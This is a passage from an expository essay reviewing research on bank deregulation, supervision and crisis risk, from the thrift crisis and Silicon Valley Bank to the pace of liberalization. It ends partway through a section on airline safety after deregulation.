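| District vs neighbouring Atlanta district | 4.7 | 3.0 |
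| District vs the most similar thrifts elsewhere | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Arkansas vs Missouri | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| District vs five other oil-producing states | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Texas vs the rest of the district | 1.1 | −0.5 |

At the end of 1982, the average thrift in the district held 9.8 percent of its assets in these investments, so the main estimates amount to an increase of between a third and a half. By the end of 1985, the gap had grown to more than 7 percentage points.

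The last three rows make it unlikely that the oil boom, which encouraged speculation in Texas property, explains the increase in risk-taking. Arkansas and Missouri are neighbours of similar size and neither depended much on oil, but only the Arkansas thrifts had lost their supervisors. The increase in risky investments was not clearly larger at Texas thrifts than at others in the district. Kandrac and Schlusche also looked at similar commercial banks in the same district, which could make the same kinds of loans but answered to other supervisors, and found no comparable change.

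Thrifts in the district also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, which made them look safer, but only because they counted more items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which cannot absorb loan losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere.

Thrifts had little capital to absorb losses. By the mid-1980s, their net worth averaged about 3.5 percent of assets under the regulatory definition, and their tangible net worth averaged less than 1 percent. A thrift with average capital that moved another 5 percent of its assets into property and lost a fifth of that money would have lost 1 percent of its assets, enough to wipe out its tangible net worth.

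Well-capitalised and poorly capitalised thrifts increased their risks by similar amounts. This counts against the view that only desperate firms misbehave without supervision, though few thrifts were truly healthy in 1983. Missing supervision may also explain part of the gap Gan found between Texas and the rest of the country, because that comparison covers the years when Texas had almost no field supervisors. Gan's comparisons between city thrifts within Texas are less affected by this problem, because all of those thrifts lost their supervisors at the same time.

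Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risks raised the odds of failure by 30 percent. Outside the district, 26 percent of thrifts failed, and 30 percent higher odds would bring that to about 31 percent. They attribute about 24 additional failures, and a $5.4 billion cost to the insurer, to the loss of supervision. They call this a naive calculation, and it is the weakest estimate in the study. They appear to have reached 24 by applying the 5-point increase to nearly all of the district's roughly 500 thrifts, although their estimates of extra risk came from the 170 with federal charters.

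Failures in the district also cost the insurer more, roughly 30 cents per dollar of assets after adjustment, than failures of thrifts elsewhere. One reason was delay in closing them, as the district's failed thrifts were about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. Too few thrifts had failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison, so these results come from comparing places, and the Texas property crash could explain some of them. Failed commercial banks in the district did not cost clearly more than those elsewhere, which suggests that the crash was not the whole explanation.

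At the start of 1986, the national regulator borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive inspections. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 level, enforcement actions rose by 76 percent, and staff referred more than 500 cases for criminal investigation. The district's thrifts no longer added risk faster than thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche take this to confirm that risk-taking responds to supervision, and the timing is consistent with that. But oil prices collapsed in the same year, which would have discouraged new property lending anyway. The increase in risk-taking after 1983 is therefore stronger evidence than the halt in 1986.

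The study shows that weaker supervision can increase risk even when every written rule stays in place. It does not rule out that the laws of 1980 and 1982 contributed, since most of the additional risk took forms that those laws had made easier.

### When one group of lenders escapes the rules

In the early 2000s some American mortgage lenders became exempt from rules that still applied to their competitors. North Carolina had passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and many states followed. These laws restricted practices such as lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, or charging heavy penalties for early repayment. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that oversees national banks, barred states from applying such laws to those banks. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies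 still had to comply. Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, is also at issue in current disputes over state AI laws.

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) used the 2004 exemption of national banks from state predatory-lending laws as a natural experiment. Simply comparing counties with many national banks to counties with few would be misleading, because independent mortgage companies were growing quickly for other reasons. They could sell their loans to investors and so did not need deposits. The paper therefore took the difference in lending between the two kinds of county in states with predatory-lending laws, then subtracted the same difference in states without them. The exemption changed little in states without such laws, so the remaining difference measured its effect. Lending in the two groups of states had followed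 parallel paths before 2004.

In states with these laws, the ruling led to 11 to 15 percent more mortgage lending a year in the counties most exposed to national banks than in the least exposed counties. House prices and local employment also rose faster in the most exposed counties. National banks made more high-cost loans and more loans to people with large debts relative to their income.

In the most exposed counties, the ruling reduced late payments by about 30 percent during the boom, then raised them by a similar amount during the recession. Di Maggio and Kermani suggest that easy credit helped struggling households keep up their payments at first but left them more fragile when the economy weakened. Someone evaluating the ruling in 2006 would have found more lending, more jobs and fewer late payments, and could have judged it a success. House prices and employment later fell further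 in the same counties, so neighbours who had never taken out a risky mortgage probably bore some of the loss.

Partial deregulation can also raise risk-taking among firms whose own rules have not changed. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016) found that after the exemption, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws began to make more loans with penalties for early repayment. Competitors still bound by state law could not do the same. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, these competitors turned to other risky features that the law did not restrict, such as interest-only payments and adjustable rates. An earlier draft by Di Maggio and Kermani reported a larger increase in these complex mortgages at banks that had recently performed poorly, as one would expect if firms with less franchise value are more willing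 to gamble.

These results are good evidence that loosening the rules contributed to the boom and the bust in the places it affected, but they don't show that it caused the national crisis. Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that the extra lending explains about 20 to 30 percent of the rise in house prices.

### Whether strict supervision holds back lending

Stricter supervision could prevent bank failures and still do more harm than good if it stopped banks from making useful loans. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, tested this with records of how supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, spend their time. The largest banks in each Fed district receive more attention than banks of the same size that rank lower in other districts. A bank near the top of a district with few large banks might rank much lower in New York.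 Comparing banks of the same size but different rank separates the effect of attention from the effect of size.

The banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This suggests that supervisors discouraged risks that brought the banks little reward. But the comparison would miss any costs that fall on all banks equally, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if supervisors became much stricter everywhere.

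Some banks came under stricter supervision in 2011, when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency had supervised thrifts since 1989, and critics blamed its leniency for several large failures in the 2008 crisis, including Washington Mutual. Two other agencies took over its banks, which made up about a tenth of all American deposit-taking institutions. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) examined what happened to these banks' small-business lending. It compared them with other banks lending in the same county in the same year, so that both groups faced similar local demand.

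The new supervisors made the banks recognise more of their losses on bad loans and demanded better ways of rating risks and of checking borrowers' finances and collateral. More directors and executives left. The banks still increased their small-business lending by roughly 10 percent on average. The increase was largest at banks that had replaced executives, seen high turnover on their boards or adopted formal risk models. Granja and Leuz found no sign that the additional loans were riskier and conclude that the supervisors had forced badly run banks to become better lenders.

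Thrifts with above-average capital accounted for the growth in small-business lending, while those with below-average capital cut theirs, which is the traditional worry about strict supervision. Some of the growth came from supervisors steering thrifts away from mortgages, but Granja and Leuz found that this did not explain all of it. They could not observe individual borrowers, so they can't completely rule out that some of the new loans were riskier than they looked.

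Timing therefore affects how much stricter supervision reduces lending. Most of these banks had already come through the financial crisis when the new supervisors arrived. A government that becomes strict in the middle of a crisis will find more banks short of capital and may cause a sharper fall in lending. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, similarly says that intervening earlier at failing banks makes failures cheaper for the deposit insurer but tightens credit. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) notes that the effectiveness of supervision is still hotly debated, partly because supervisors have often failed to see risks or waited too long to act on them.

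### The 2018 easing and Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, revived that debate in 2023. In 2018, Congress had raised the threshold for automatic enhanced supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those standards. Silicon Valley Bank then tripled in size in two years and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022.

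Like the thrifts of the 1970s, Silicon Valley Bank had invested deposits that customers could withdraw at any time in long-term assets with fixed interest rates, in this case mainly government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity lost about $15 billion in market value, almost as much as its equity. Most of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had requested about $100 billion more. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

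The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to act, and 31 of their formal findings were still open when it failed. The review estimated that under the older rules, the bank would have fallen about 9 percent short of the required stock of easily sold assets at the end of 2022, which might have led it to change course.

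Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the old rules would not have saved the bank, and they have a good case on several points. Neither set of rules required a bank to deduct from its capital the paper losses on bonds it held to maturity. The old rules would have brought the bank into the Fed's stress tests sooner, but the main scenarios in those years assumed a recession with low interest rates, in which its bonds would have gained value. And no ordinary stock of liquid assets could have met withdrawal requests of about $140 billion in two days at a bank with about $173 billion in deposits.

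Barr's claim about supervision is harder to dismiss. The 2018 law did not order supervisors to be slower or more hesitant, and the Little Rock case shows that such a change in supervision can matter even if the rules stay the same. But Barr's evidence comes largely from internal documents and staff interviews, and there was no similar group of banks under the older style of supervision to compare with Silicon Valley Bank.

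## Whether the speed of loosening matters

A government that loosens controls on banks decides both how much to loosen and how quickly. West Germany's reform, which began in 1957, was large but gradual. Britain abolished its credit controls and the big banks' agreement on interest rates all at once in September 1971. A fast reform can also be small, since a finance ministry can lift a single ceiling overnight. Most studies measure the size of a reform. If they find more crises after large reforms than after small ones, that doesn't show whether the large reforms would have been safer if done more slowly.

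### Why haste could be dangerous

In a tightly controlled system, banks may do little except lend to the government and to customers with good collateral. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998), in *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, point out that staff trained in such a system have little practice judging risky projects or monitoring borrowers. While the law caps interest rates on loans, this inexperience hardly matters, because risky loans aren't profitable. Once the cap is lifted, they become profitable before the bank has learned how to choose them.

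Supervisors have to learn the new business too, and the reform can make that harder. *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 1999), a sequel to the model of gambling banks described earlier, notes that newly freed banks compete with the government for trained people and can pay them more.

World Bank economists who compared financial reforms in the early 1990s thought rapid reform was almost certain to end in crisis if bankers lacked skills, held unbalanced portfolios and worked under bad internal incentives. But they did not recommend moving slowly everywhere. Among the countries that freed interest rates fastest, they cited Indonesia and New Zealand as having met most of the conditions for success. Both governments kept new competitors out for a few more years, which gave existing banks time to adjust, and world interest rates happened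 to be falling. The order of the steps may therefore matter as much as their speed. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache list no banking crisis in New Zealand between 1980 and 1995, but they date one in Indonesia to 1992–94, about nine years after it began to free interest rates, so early assessments of a reform can be too favorable.

A sudden change also sends many banks into the same market at the same time. One bank lending on property barely moves prices, but when all of them do it, prices rise, the collateral behind every loan looks better, and the banks lend still more. *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes* (Grimm, Schularick and Verner, 2026) describes this happening in Britain after 1971. Credit boomed, more people came to believe that property prices could only rise, and the boom ended in the first systemic banking crisis in a rich country since the Second World War. By late 1973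 the government was bringing controls back. When prices fall, banks that hold the same assets harm one another by selling. No single bank has a reason to consider that harm when it decides how much to lend, so some of the risk is excessive even if the bank's own shareholders are happy with it.

Losses also take time to appear, and fast growth hides them. Suppose every loan lasts three years and 6 percent of loans fail in their third year. A bank that lends 100 a year has 300 outstanding and loses 6 a year, or 2 percent. If it doubles its lending each year, from 100 to 200 to 400, it has 700 outstanding and still loses 6, or 0.9 percent, although its loans are no better than before.

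Banks may then conceal their losses. *Transparency, Liberalization and Financial Crises* (Mehrez and Kaufmann, 1999) models banks that cannot tell whether good results come from good borrowers or good luck, so a run of good years leads them to lend too much. When they discover the problem, they tend to renew bad loans rather than declare a loss, which delays the crisis and makes it larger. *Financial liberalization and banking crises* (Giannetti, 2007) shows how opening a country to foreign capital can prolong this concealment. Foreign investors who know little about local banks supply plenty of cheap money, and insolvent banks use it to accumulate more bad loans.

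These arguments support pausing between steps more than moving slowly in general. If bad loans take three years to surface, a government that lifts one control a year will have lifted three more before it can see the effects of lifting the first.

### How an announcement can start the gambling

Gradual reform also has a drawback, because a bank's owners react to news of a reform before the rules change. If the government announces that it will open the market in five years, a bank's franchise value falls at once, even though this year's profit is unchanged. Hellmann and colleagues argue that banks may therefore start to gamble as soon as the reform is announced, however slowly it proceeds.

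The bank from the earlier example shows how long the effect can last. It pays depositors 4 percent and earns 4 a year if it is prudent. If it gambles, it can expect 8 but has a 20 percent chance of losing its licence. Suppose the government announces that it will open the market so fully that the licence will be worth nothing from that date. In the last protected year, the owners have no future profits to lose, so they gamble and expect 8. A year earlier, gambling puts that 8 at risk, an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × 8 = 1.4, which is still less than the 4 they gain. The table repeats this calculation for each earlier year.

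| Years until the market opens | Value of the licence next year | Expected loss of future profit from gambling | Gain from gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opening planned | 40.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 | Prudent |
| 6 | 23.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | Prudent |
| 5 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | Gamble |
| 4 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | Gamble |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Gamble |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | Gamble |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | Gamble |

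With five years' notice, the bank gambles for five years before it faces any new competitor. The example is extreme, since few reforms wipe out a bank's profits completely. If the licence were still worth more than about 22 after the opening, down from 40, the bank would stay prudent throughout. The danger lies with weak and average banks. Hellmann and colleagues acknowledge that a few strong banks may expect to gain from an opening by taking customers from weaker ones, as the better American banks did after branching reform.

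They propose tightening controls before loosening them, which they call "regulatory overshooting". The government would first lower the ceiling on deposit rates, so that banks earn more while the protection lasts and have more to lose. In the example, a ceiling of 2 percent instead of 4 raises a prudent bank's profit to 6 a year and shortens the gambling period from five years to three. A lower ceiling also stops a reckless bank from growing quickly by outbidding its rivals for deposits.

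For the same period, the government would forbid banks to pay dividends. The extra profits would then build up as capital, so the owners would have their own money at stake when the market opens and could not take the money out before letting the bank fail. Hellmann and colleagues prefer this to demanding more capital immediately. Banks can't raise much new capital quickly, and a strict requirement would force many of them to sell assets and call in loans at the same time, causing the kind of credit crunch that wrecks a reform. Hellmann and colleagues would also let banks into property lending and derivatives only as fast as supervisors learn to oversee those activities.

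The scheme makes savers pay for the transition through lower interest. It works only if they have nowhere better to put their money, and American savers in the 1970s already had money-market funds. People must also believe that the government will lift the lower ceiling on time.

Direct evidence for the announcement effect is thin. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache compared banks' financial accounts from 80 countries between 1988 and 1995. In countries with liberalized interest rates, returns on equity were lower and foreign banks held a larger share of the market, which fits a loss of franchise value. But margins and profits were higher in the first few years after liberalization. This is compatible with the theory, since owners can earn well today and still expect to earn little later, but the accounts record only current profits, not what owners expected. The figures are also simple correlations.

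### Booms and crises in 18 rich countries

Grimm and colleagues have assembled the most detailed record of what happens after governments loosen controls on banks. They used about 1,200 historical sources to answer 21 yes-or-no questions for each of 18 advanced economies in every year from 1946 to 2020, such as whether the government caps total credit and whether foreign banks may enter. The answers changed 386 times, 279 towards looser rules and 107 towards tighter ones. Nine of the questions concern rules that directly limit the supply of credit, such as ceilings on lending, controls on loan rates, barriers to entry and requirements to hold government bonds.

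They then tracked each country for ten years after a change, allowing for recent growth, inflation, interest rates, exchange rates and credit. After a government lifted one credit-supply rule, lending to households and firms rose by about 3.5 percent over five years, adjusted for inflation. It rose by more than 12 percent after a "major" liberalization of three or more rules. Real-estate firms received a disproportionate share of the new credit. Interest rates did not rise, which suggests that lending grew because banks were more willing to lend, not because customers wanted to borrow more.

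Output per person was 0.74 percent higher three years after a single liberalization. The gain peaked around the fourth year and had disappeared by the eighth. The risk of a banking crisis hardly changed at first, but was 2.8 percentage points higher after three years and almost 10 points higher after eight. In an average year, a country in the sample had a 1.9 percent chance of a crisis beginning, or roughly 14 percent over eight years, so ten more points would raise the eight-year risk to about 24 percent. The other 12 kinds of rule, such as those on capital requirements and foreign investment, showed little effect on output or crises.

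Governments may deregulate banks when they already expect a boom, which would make the reform appear to cause it. Grimm and colleagues therefore looked for reforms made for unrelated reasons. In June 1958, for example, the German constitutional court ruled that the state could not refuse a licence for a new pharmacy on the grounds that the area didn't need one. A month later another court applied the same reasoning to bank branches, and the limits on branching fell. Thirteen liberalizations and four tightenings qualified, and credit grew by about 8.5 percent in the five years after such a liberalization. The estimate is based on few events, and it concerns credit rather than crises.

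For the ten major liberalizations, Grimm and colleagues matched each country with a weighted mix of countries that had not made such a reform, choosing the weights so that credit in the mix had followed the same path over the ten years before the reform. Ten years after the reform, credit was about 32 percent higher than in the mix, and the chance of having had a crisis was about 29 percentage points higher. With ten episodes, 29 points amounts to roughly three extra crises, so a few countries could change the result. Grimm and colleagues are cautious about calling these effects causal, but the timing supports a causal interpretation, because a government is unlikely to free its banks in response to a crisis that is still three to six years away.

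Grimm and colleagues calculate that liberalization is usually worthwhile, even though it brings a temporary boom followed by a higher risk of crisis. They compared expected consumption over 15 years with and without a liberalization, using the losses from 82 past crises. Whether people benefit depends on how much they dislike risk, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. To avoid a 10 percent chance of losing a fifth of their consumption, a person with a coefficient of 2 would give up about 2.4 percent of it, and a person with a coefficient of 7.2 about 4.1 percent. Liberalization raised welfare for anyone with a coefficient below 7.2. The coefficient is between 1 and 3 in experiments and most models of the whole economy, though models of share prices often require higher values.

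The calculation treats a country as one person who bears the average loss. In real crises, the people who lose their jobs or homes are hit hardest, and they would need more compensation than the average suggests. The total can also be positive despite a good deal of excessive risk. A liberalization can be better than none and still be worse than the same liberalization with stronger supervision, just as the chemical plant's owners gained from leaving out a safety system that was worth having. Grimm and colleagues recommend combining liberalization with stronger supervision.

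### Whether the danger passes

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied a wider range of countries, 53 rich and poor ones between 1980 and 1995. They counted a country as liberalized from the year in which it first freed some interest rates. Liberalized years made up 63 percent of their observations and contained 78 percent of the banking crises. Liberalization multiplied the odds of a crisis by nearly six when growth, inflation, real interest rates and other conditions were held constant.

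The effect of liberalization depended heavily on a country's institutions. On an index of law and order that runs from 0 to 6, liberalization again multiplied the odds of a crisis by about six in a country with a score of 0, but only by about 1.7 in a country with a score of 3. At the top of the index, it made a crisis less likely. Less corruption and better enforcement of contracts also weakened the link between liberalization and crises. These measures describe how well a country applies its laws in general, so they don't show which part of banking oversight is responsible.

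In countries where inflation had exceeded interest rates before the reform, the financial system was more developed after liberalization, even if a crisis followed. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache associate this with 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year. In other countries, a crisis roughly canceled the gain. They describe these results as tentative because the comparisons use five-year averages.

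As in the 18 rich countries, the danger came late. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no clear increase in crises during the first three years. *Financial liberalization and banking crises in emerging economies* (Daniel and Jones, 2007) offers an explanation for the delay that does not assume badly designed banks or regulations. In its model, a newly freed bank is unlikely to fail, even though it has little capital and borrows heavily relative to it, because capital is scarce across the economy and good projects therefore earn high returns. Risk grows later, once the easy profits have gone and competition has eroded franchise value, and falls again when banks have accumulated enough wealth to become cautious. Banks in the model take considerably more risk if bailouts let them continue after failing than they would under limited liability alone.

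Other research has found that risk rises and then falls with how far a country has liberalized, rather than with how long ago it started. Hartwell (2017), in *If You're Going Through Hell, Keep Going*, studied 28 formerly communist economies over 22 years. Liberalization raised the chance of a crisis at first, but the chance dropped sharply at higher levels of openness. The benefits, measured by savings, the size of the private sector and several other outcomes, outweighed the risks of the intermediate stages. Hartwell notes that the low risk at the start is little evidence that the old system worked well. Communist banks had no banking crises because they were administrative offices, and their losses appeared in the government's budget instead.

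Two more studies found that crises were most likely at middling levels of regulation. *Systemic Banking Crises, Financial Liberalization and Governance* (Majerbi and Rachdi, 2014) found this in 53 countries, though the level at which the risk peaked differed between rich and developing economies. *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) found it across 138 countries between 1996 and 2017.

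These findings are the best argument for finishing a reform quickly. Suppose a country has a 6 percent chance of a crisis in each year it spends half reformed, and a much lower chance before and after. The chance of a crisis during the half-reformed period is about 12 percent if it lasts two years and about 39 percent if it lasts eight.

But the argument works only if the danger comes from being half reformed. If it comes from the first years of a credit boom, as the model of Daniel and Jones and the record of the rich countries suggest, a government that hurries through partial reform will still face it, and with less experienced supervisors. Countries that liberalized fully may also have had better courts and supervisors all along than those that stopped halfway, or may have gone further because their banks had stayed sound. The index that Majerbi and Rachdi used covers banking supervision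 as well as the removal of controls, so some of the "further liberalization" that made crises rarer may have been stricter supervision.

### How much of this is evidence about speed

Very little of the evidence is about speed. A proper test would compare governments that lifted the same rules at different speeds, and none of these studies does. The way they date reforms also makes the effect of speed harder to detect. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache date reform from the first year in which a government freed any interest rates, so they treat the very gradual reforms in Greece and Japan the same as the fast ones in Egypt and Mexico. Their finding of no clear danger in the first three years may partly reflect slow reforms that had barely begun.

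Grimm and colleagues instead date each reform to the year in which the last restriction was lifted. The Bank of Japan announced the end of its credit ceilings in 1982 but kept applying them until 1991, so the reform appears in the data as a single event in 1991. Any lending that the gradual loosening encouraged in the 1980s would fall before the recorded date.

The "major" liberalizations come closer to measuring speed, because a government had to lift three or more rules within three years to qualify. The label excludes a government that lifted three rules over nine years, but treats one that lifted them in a day the same as one that took the full three years.

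The estimates give little sign that lifting three rules together does more than three times the harm of lifting one, as it should if bunching made reforms more dangerous. Three separate liberalizations that each raised credit by 3.5 percent would raise it by about 11 percent in total, close to the increase of about 12 percent that followed a major liberalization. Three times the 10-point increase in crisis risk for a single liberalization is 30 points, and the estimate for a major one is 29. This comparison is rough because the two crisis figures cover eight and ten years and come from different methods, but it suggests that the number of rules mattered more than whether they were lifted together.

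A study could easily miss a real effect of speed because there are so few reforms to compare. Suppose 30 percent of slow reforms and 45 percent of fast ones ended in a crisis, which would be a large difference. A researcher would need about 160 reforms of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, but the 18 rich countries had only ten major liberalizations in 75 years.

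Support for gradual reform therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how long institutions take to build. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache recommend it because no government can create honest courts and capable supervisors overnight, not because slow reformers in their data did better. The loss of the thrift supervisors in Little Rock shows how much can go wrong when oversight suddenly weakens, but the written rules there stayed the same.

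How quickly governments update safety rules may also matter. Garriga (2011), in *Regulatory Lags, Liberalization, and Vulnerability to Systemic Banking Crises*, studied countries around the world between 1973 and 2006 and found more banking crises where more time had passed since the last reform of prudential rules, the rules meant to keep banks sound. The link depended on how liberalized the financial system was. She attributes it to banks gradually finding loopholes and inventing products that the rules did not foresee. Other economists argue that supervisors need time to learn new rules, so very frequent changes could also weaken supervision. On either view, how fast a government opens a market matters less than whether its rules and supervisors keep up with what the banks are doing.

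## Airlines, trucking and nuclear power: free prices under unchanged safety rules

The accident records of American airlines, trucking companies and nuclear power stations help test whether competition by itself makes firms careless. From 1978 the United States freed prices or opened markets to newcomers in these industries, but it kept the rules on how to maintain an aircraft, drive a truck or run a reactor. This makes them a cleaner test than banking, where reforms often combined freer competition with new ways to take risks.

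### Why competition could push safety either way

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled airlines' fares and routes. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulated safety. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, defends deregulation but concedes that there was sound reason to fear it would make flying less safe. If airlines had been exceeding the FAA's safety requirements, price competition could force them down to the minimum. They might keep old aircraft longer, hire less experienced pilots or spend less on maintenance.

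Passengers would find it hard to punish airlines for this, because they cannot see how well an airline maintains its engines when they buy a ticket. But passengers, investors and insurers do see crashes. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the research on what a crash costs an airline. In one study, Borenstein and Zimmerman found that after fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by about 1.3 percent on the next trading day, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney found a two-day fall of 2.3 percent after crashes that involved pilot error. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that loss.

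These are modest sums for an accident that may kill a hundred people, mainly because insurance pays for the aircraft and most of the claims. Airlines may have had more to lose after deregulation. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that a crash had practically no effect on demand before 1978. After 1978 the airline seemed to lose 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, though this estimate comes from 13 accidents and is barely distinguishable from chance. Rose adds that passengers may react weakly because they cannot judge safety, or because they reasonably think that one crash is weak evidence about an airline whose risk was never zero.

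### Airlines after 1978

Accidents continued to fall after Congress freed fares. McKenzie gives the yearly averages for the major airlines' domestic flights:

| Yearly average | 1955–77 | 1978–90 |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| Fatal accidents | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Passenger deaths | 168.2 | 121.9 |

The improvement is larger when measured per flight, because air travel grew rapidly. According to Rose, the accident rate per million flights was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

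Most of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because better aircraft and air traffic control had been making flying safer for decades. Rose extended the 1955 to 1977 trend and found that later accident rates were close to it. The rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to tell a real change from bad luck. These figures show no sign that deregulation made flying more dangerous, and they suggest that it contributed little to the improvement.

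The causes of accidents are more informative, since an airline that skimps on maintenance should have more equipment failures. Oster and Zorn compared 1970–78 with 1979–85 and found that accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent, compared with 54 percent for all accidents. Kennet studied the complete maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Apparently, some of the airlines' earlier maintenance had added nothing to reliability. With only 42 engines, though, Kennet could have missed a small increase in the risk of failure.

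Passengers in small towns were a particular worry, because jet airlines dropped many unprofitable routes and commuter airlines with small propeller aircraft took them over. Between 1979 and 1985, commuter airlines had more than three times as many passenger deaths per million boardings as the big airlines. The risk on the replaced routes rose by less than this, because the larger and safer commuter airlines took over most of them and made fewer stops. Oster and Zorn estimated that it rose from 0.60 to 0.87 deaths per million trips. More frequent flights also attracted people who would otherwise have driven, and driving carried a higher risk of 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million trips.

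Safety rules did change for commuter airlines. In 1978 the FAA set considerably stricter requirements for pilots, training and maintenance, and the commuter death rate then fell by more than half. Part of the industry's good safety record after deregulation is therefore due to stricter regulation of its riskiest segment, introduced just as competition increased.

Cheap fares may also have saved lives by taking people off the roads, but estimates of how many differ widely. McKenzie and John Warner calculated that deregulation prevented almost 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausible because it implied that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. McKenzie also made a cautious estimate of 27 lives a year, using the FAA's assumption that only 5 percent of the extra travel replaced driving. Even that is substantial compared with an average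 of 122 airline passenger deaths a year.

### Whether less profitable airlines have more accidents

A good average could still hide a problem at airlines that were short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She related each airline's accidents to its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. She used the previous year's margin, because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens and could create a false link. In simplified form, her model is

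expected accidents = number of flights × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and whether it operated in Alaska. The model also allows for changes that affected all airlines in a given year, such as better radar.

Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, could therefore expect 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate is imprecise, and if profits had no effect, chance would produce one at least as large about 7 percent of the time. The link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because well-managed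 airlines both earn more and have fewer accidents.

Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Among the 15 smallest, a margin 7.6 points higher was associated with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear link among the six largest. Accidents were too rare for her to confirm that the two groups differed, so she examined incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage. Airlines reported about 87 incidents per million flights in 1981–86.

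Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents among small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer among medium-sized ones. Among large airlines, the most profitable reported more incidents, possibly because careful airlines report more of what goes wrong. If struggling small airlines hide some incidents, the true link between low profits and danger is stronger than these figures indicate.

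Rose suggests that the difference may arise because large airlines can borrow more easily when profits fall, or because the FAA may watch them more closely. If the second explanation is right, supervision can keep low profits from making airlines less safe, and she suggests that inspectors should pay more attention to smaller airlines in financial trouble. The "small" airlines in her study were still large compared with commuter airlines, which published too little financial data to include.

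This is the best evidence outside banking that firms with less money take fewer precautions. It does not show that deregulation caused accidents, because deregulation would first have to reduce profits. Even a small rise in accidents would not prove that airlines took too much risk, because they might have overspent on safety when they could not compete on price.

Peter Madsen reached a different result with data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a press release from his university, BYU, he found that accidents were most likely at airlines performing close to their financial targets. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its target. The pattern held for 915 accidents and for 5,829 incidents. Madsen suggests that people take risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it.

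If Madsen is right, an airline with terrible results is safer than one slightly short of its target. That contradicts Rose's finding and the theory that desperate firms gamble. But the studies use different measures. Rose used the profit margin, while Madsen used its distance from a target based on the airline's recent performance. An airline whose margin has been thin for years can therefore be close to its target. Madsen's accidents also range from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked aircraft, and profits may not affect the causes of such different events in the same way. Neither study assigned profits at random. An inspector relying on Rose's results would focus on the poorest small airlines, while one relying on Madsen's would focus on airlines about to meet their targets.

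### New airlines in a safer industry

Deregulation also let in inexperienced airlines. Barnett and Higgins compared the airlines that existed in 1978 with 19 new jet airlines, and Rose reviewed their results alongside those of other studies. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Measure | Established airlines | New airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk of death per flight, 1979–86 (Barnett and Higgins) | 1 in 11.8 million | 1 in 870,000 |
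| Fatal accidents per million flights, 1979–85 (Oster and Zorn) | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Accidents due to pilot error per million flights (Oster and Zorn) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
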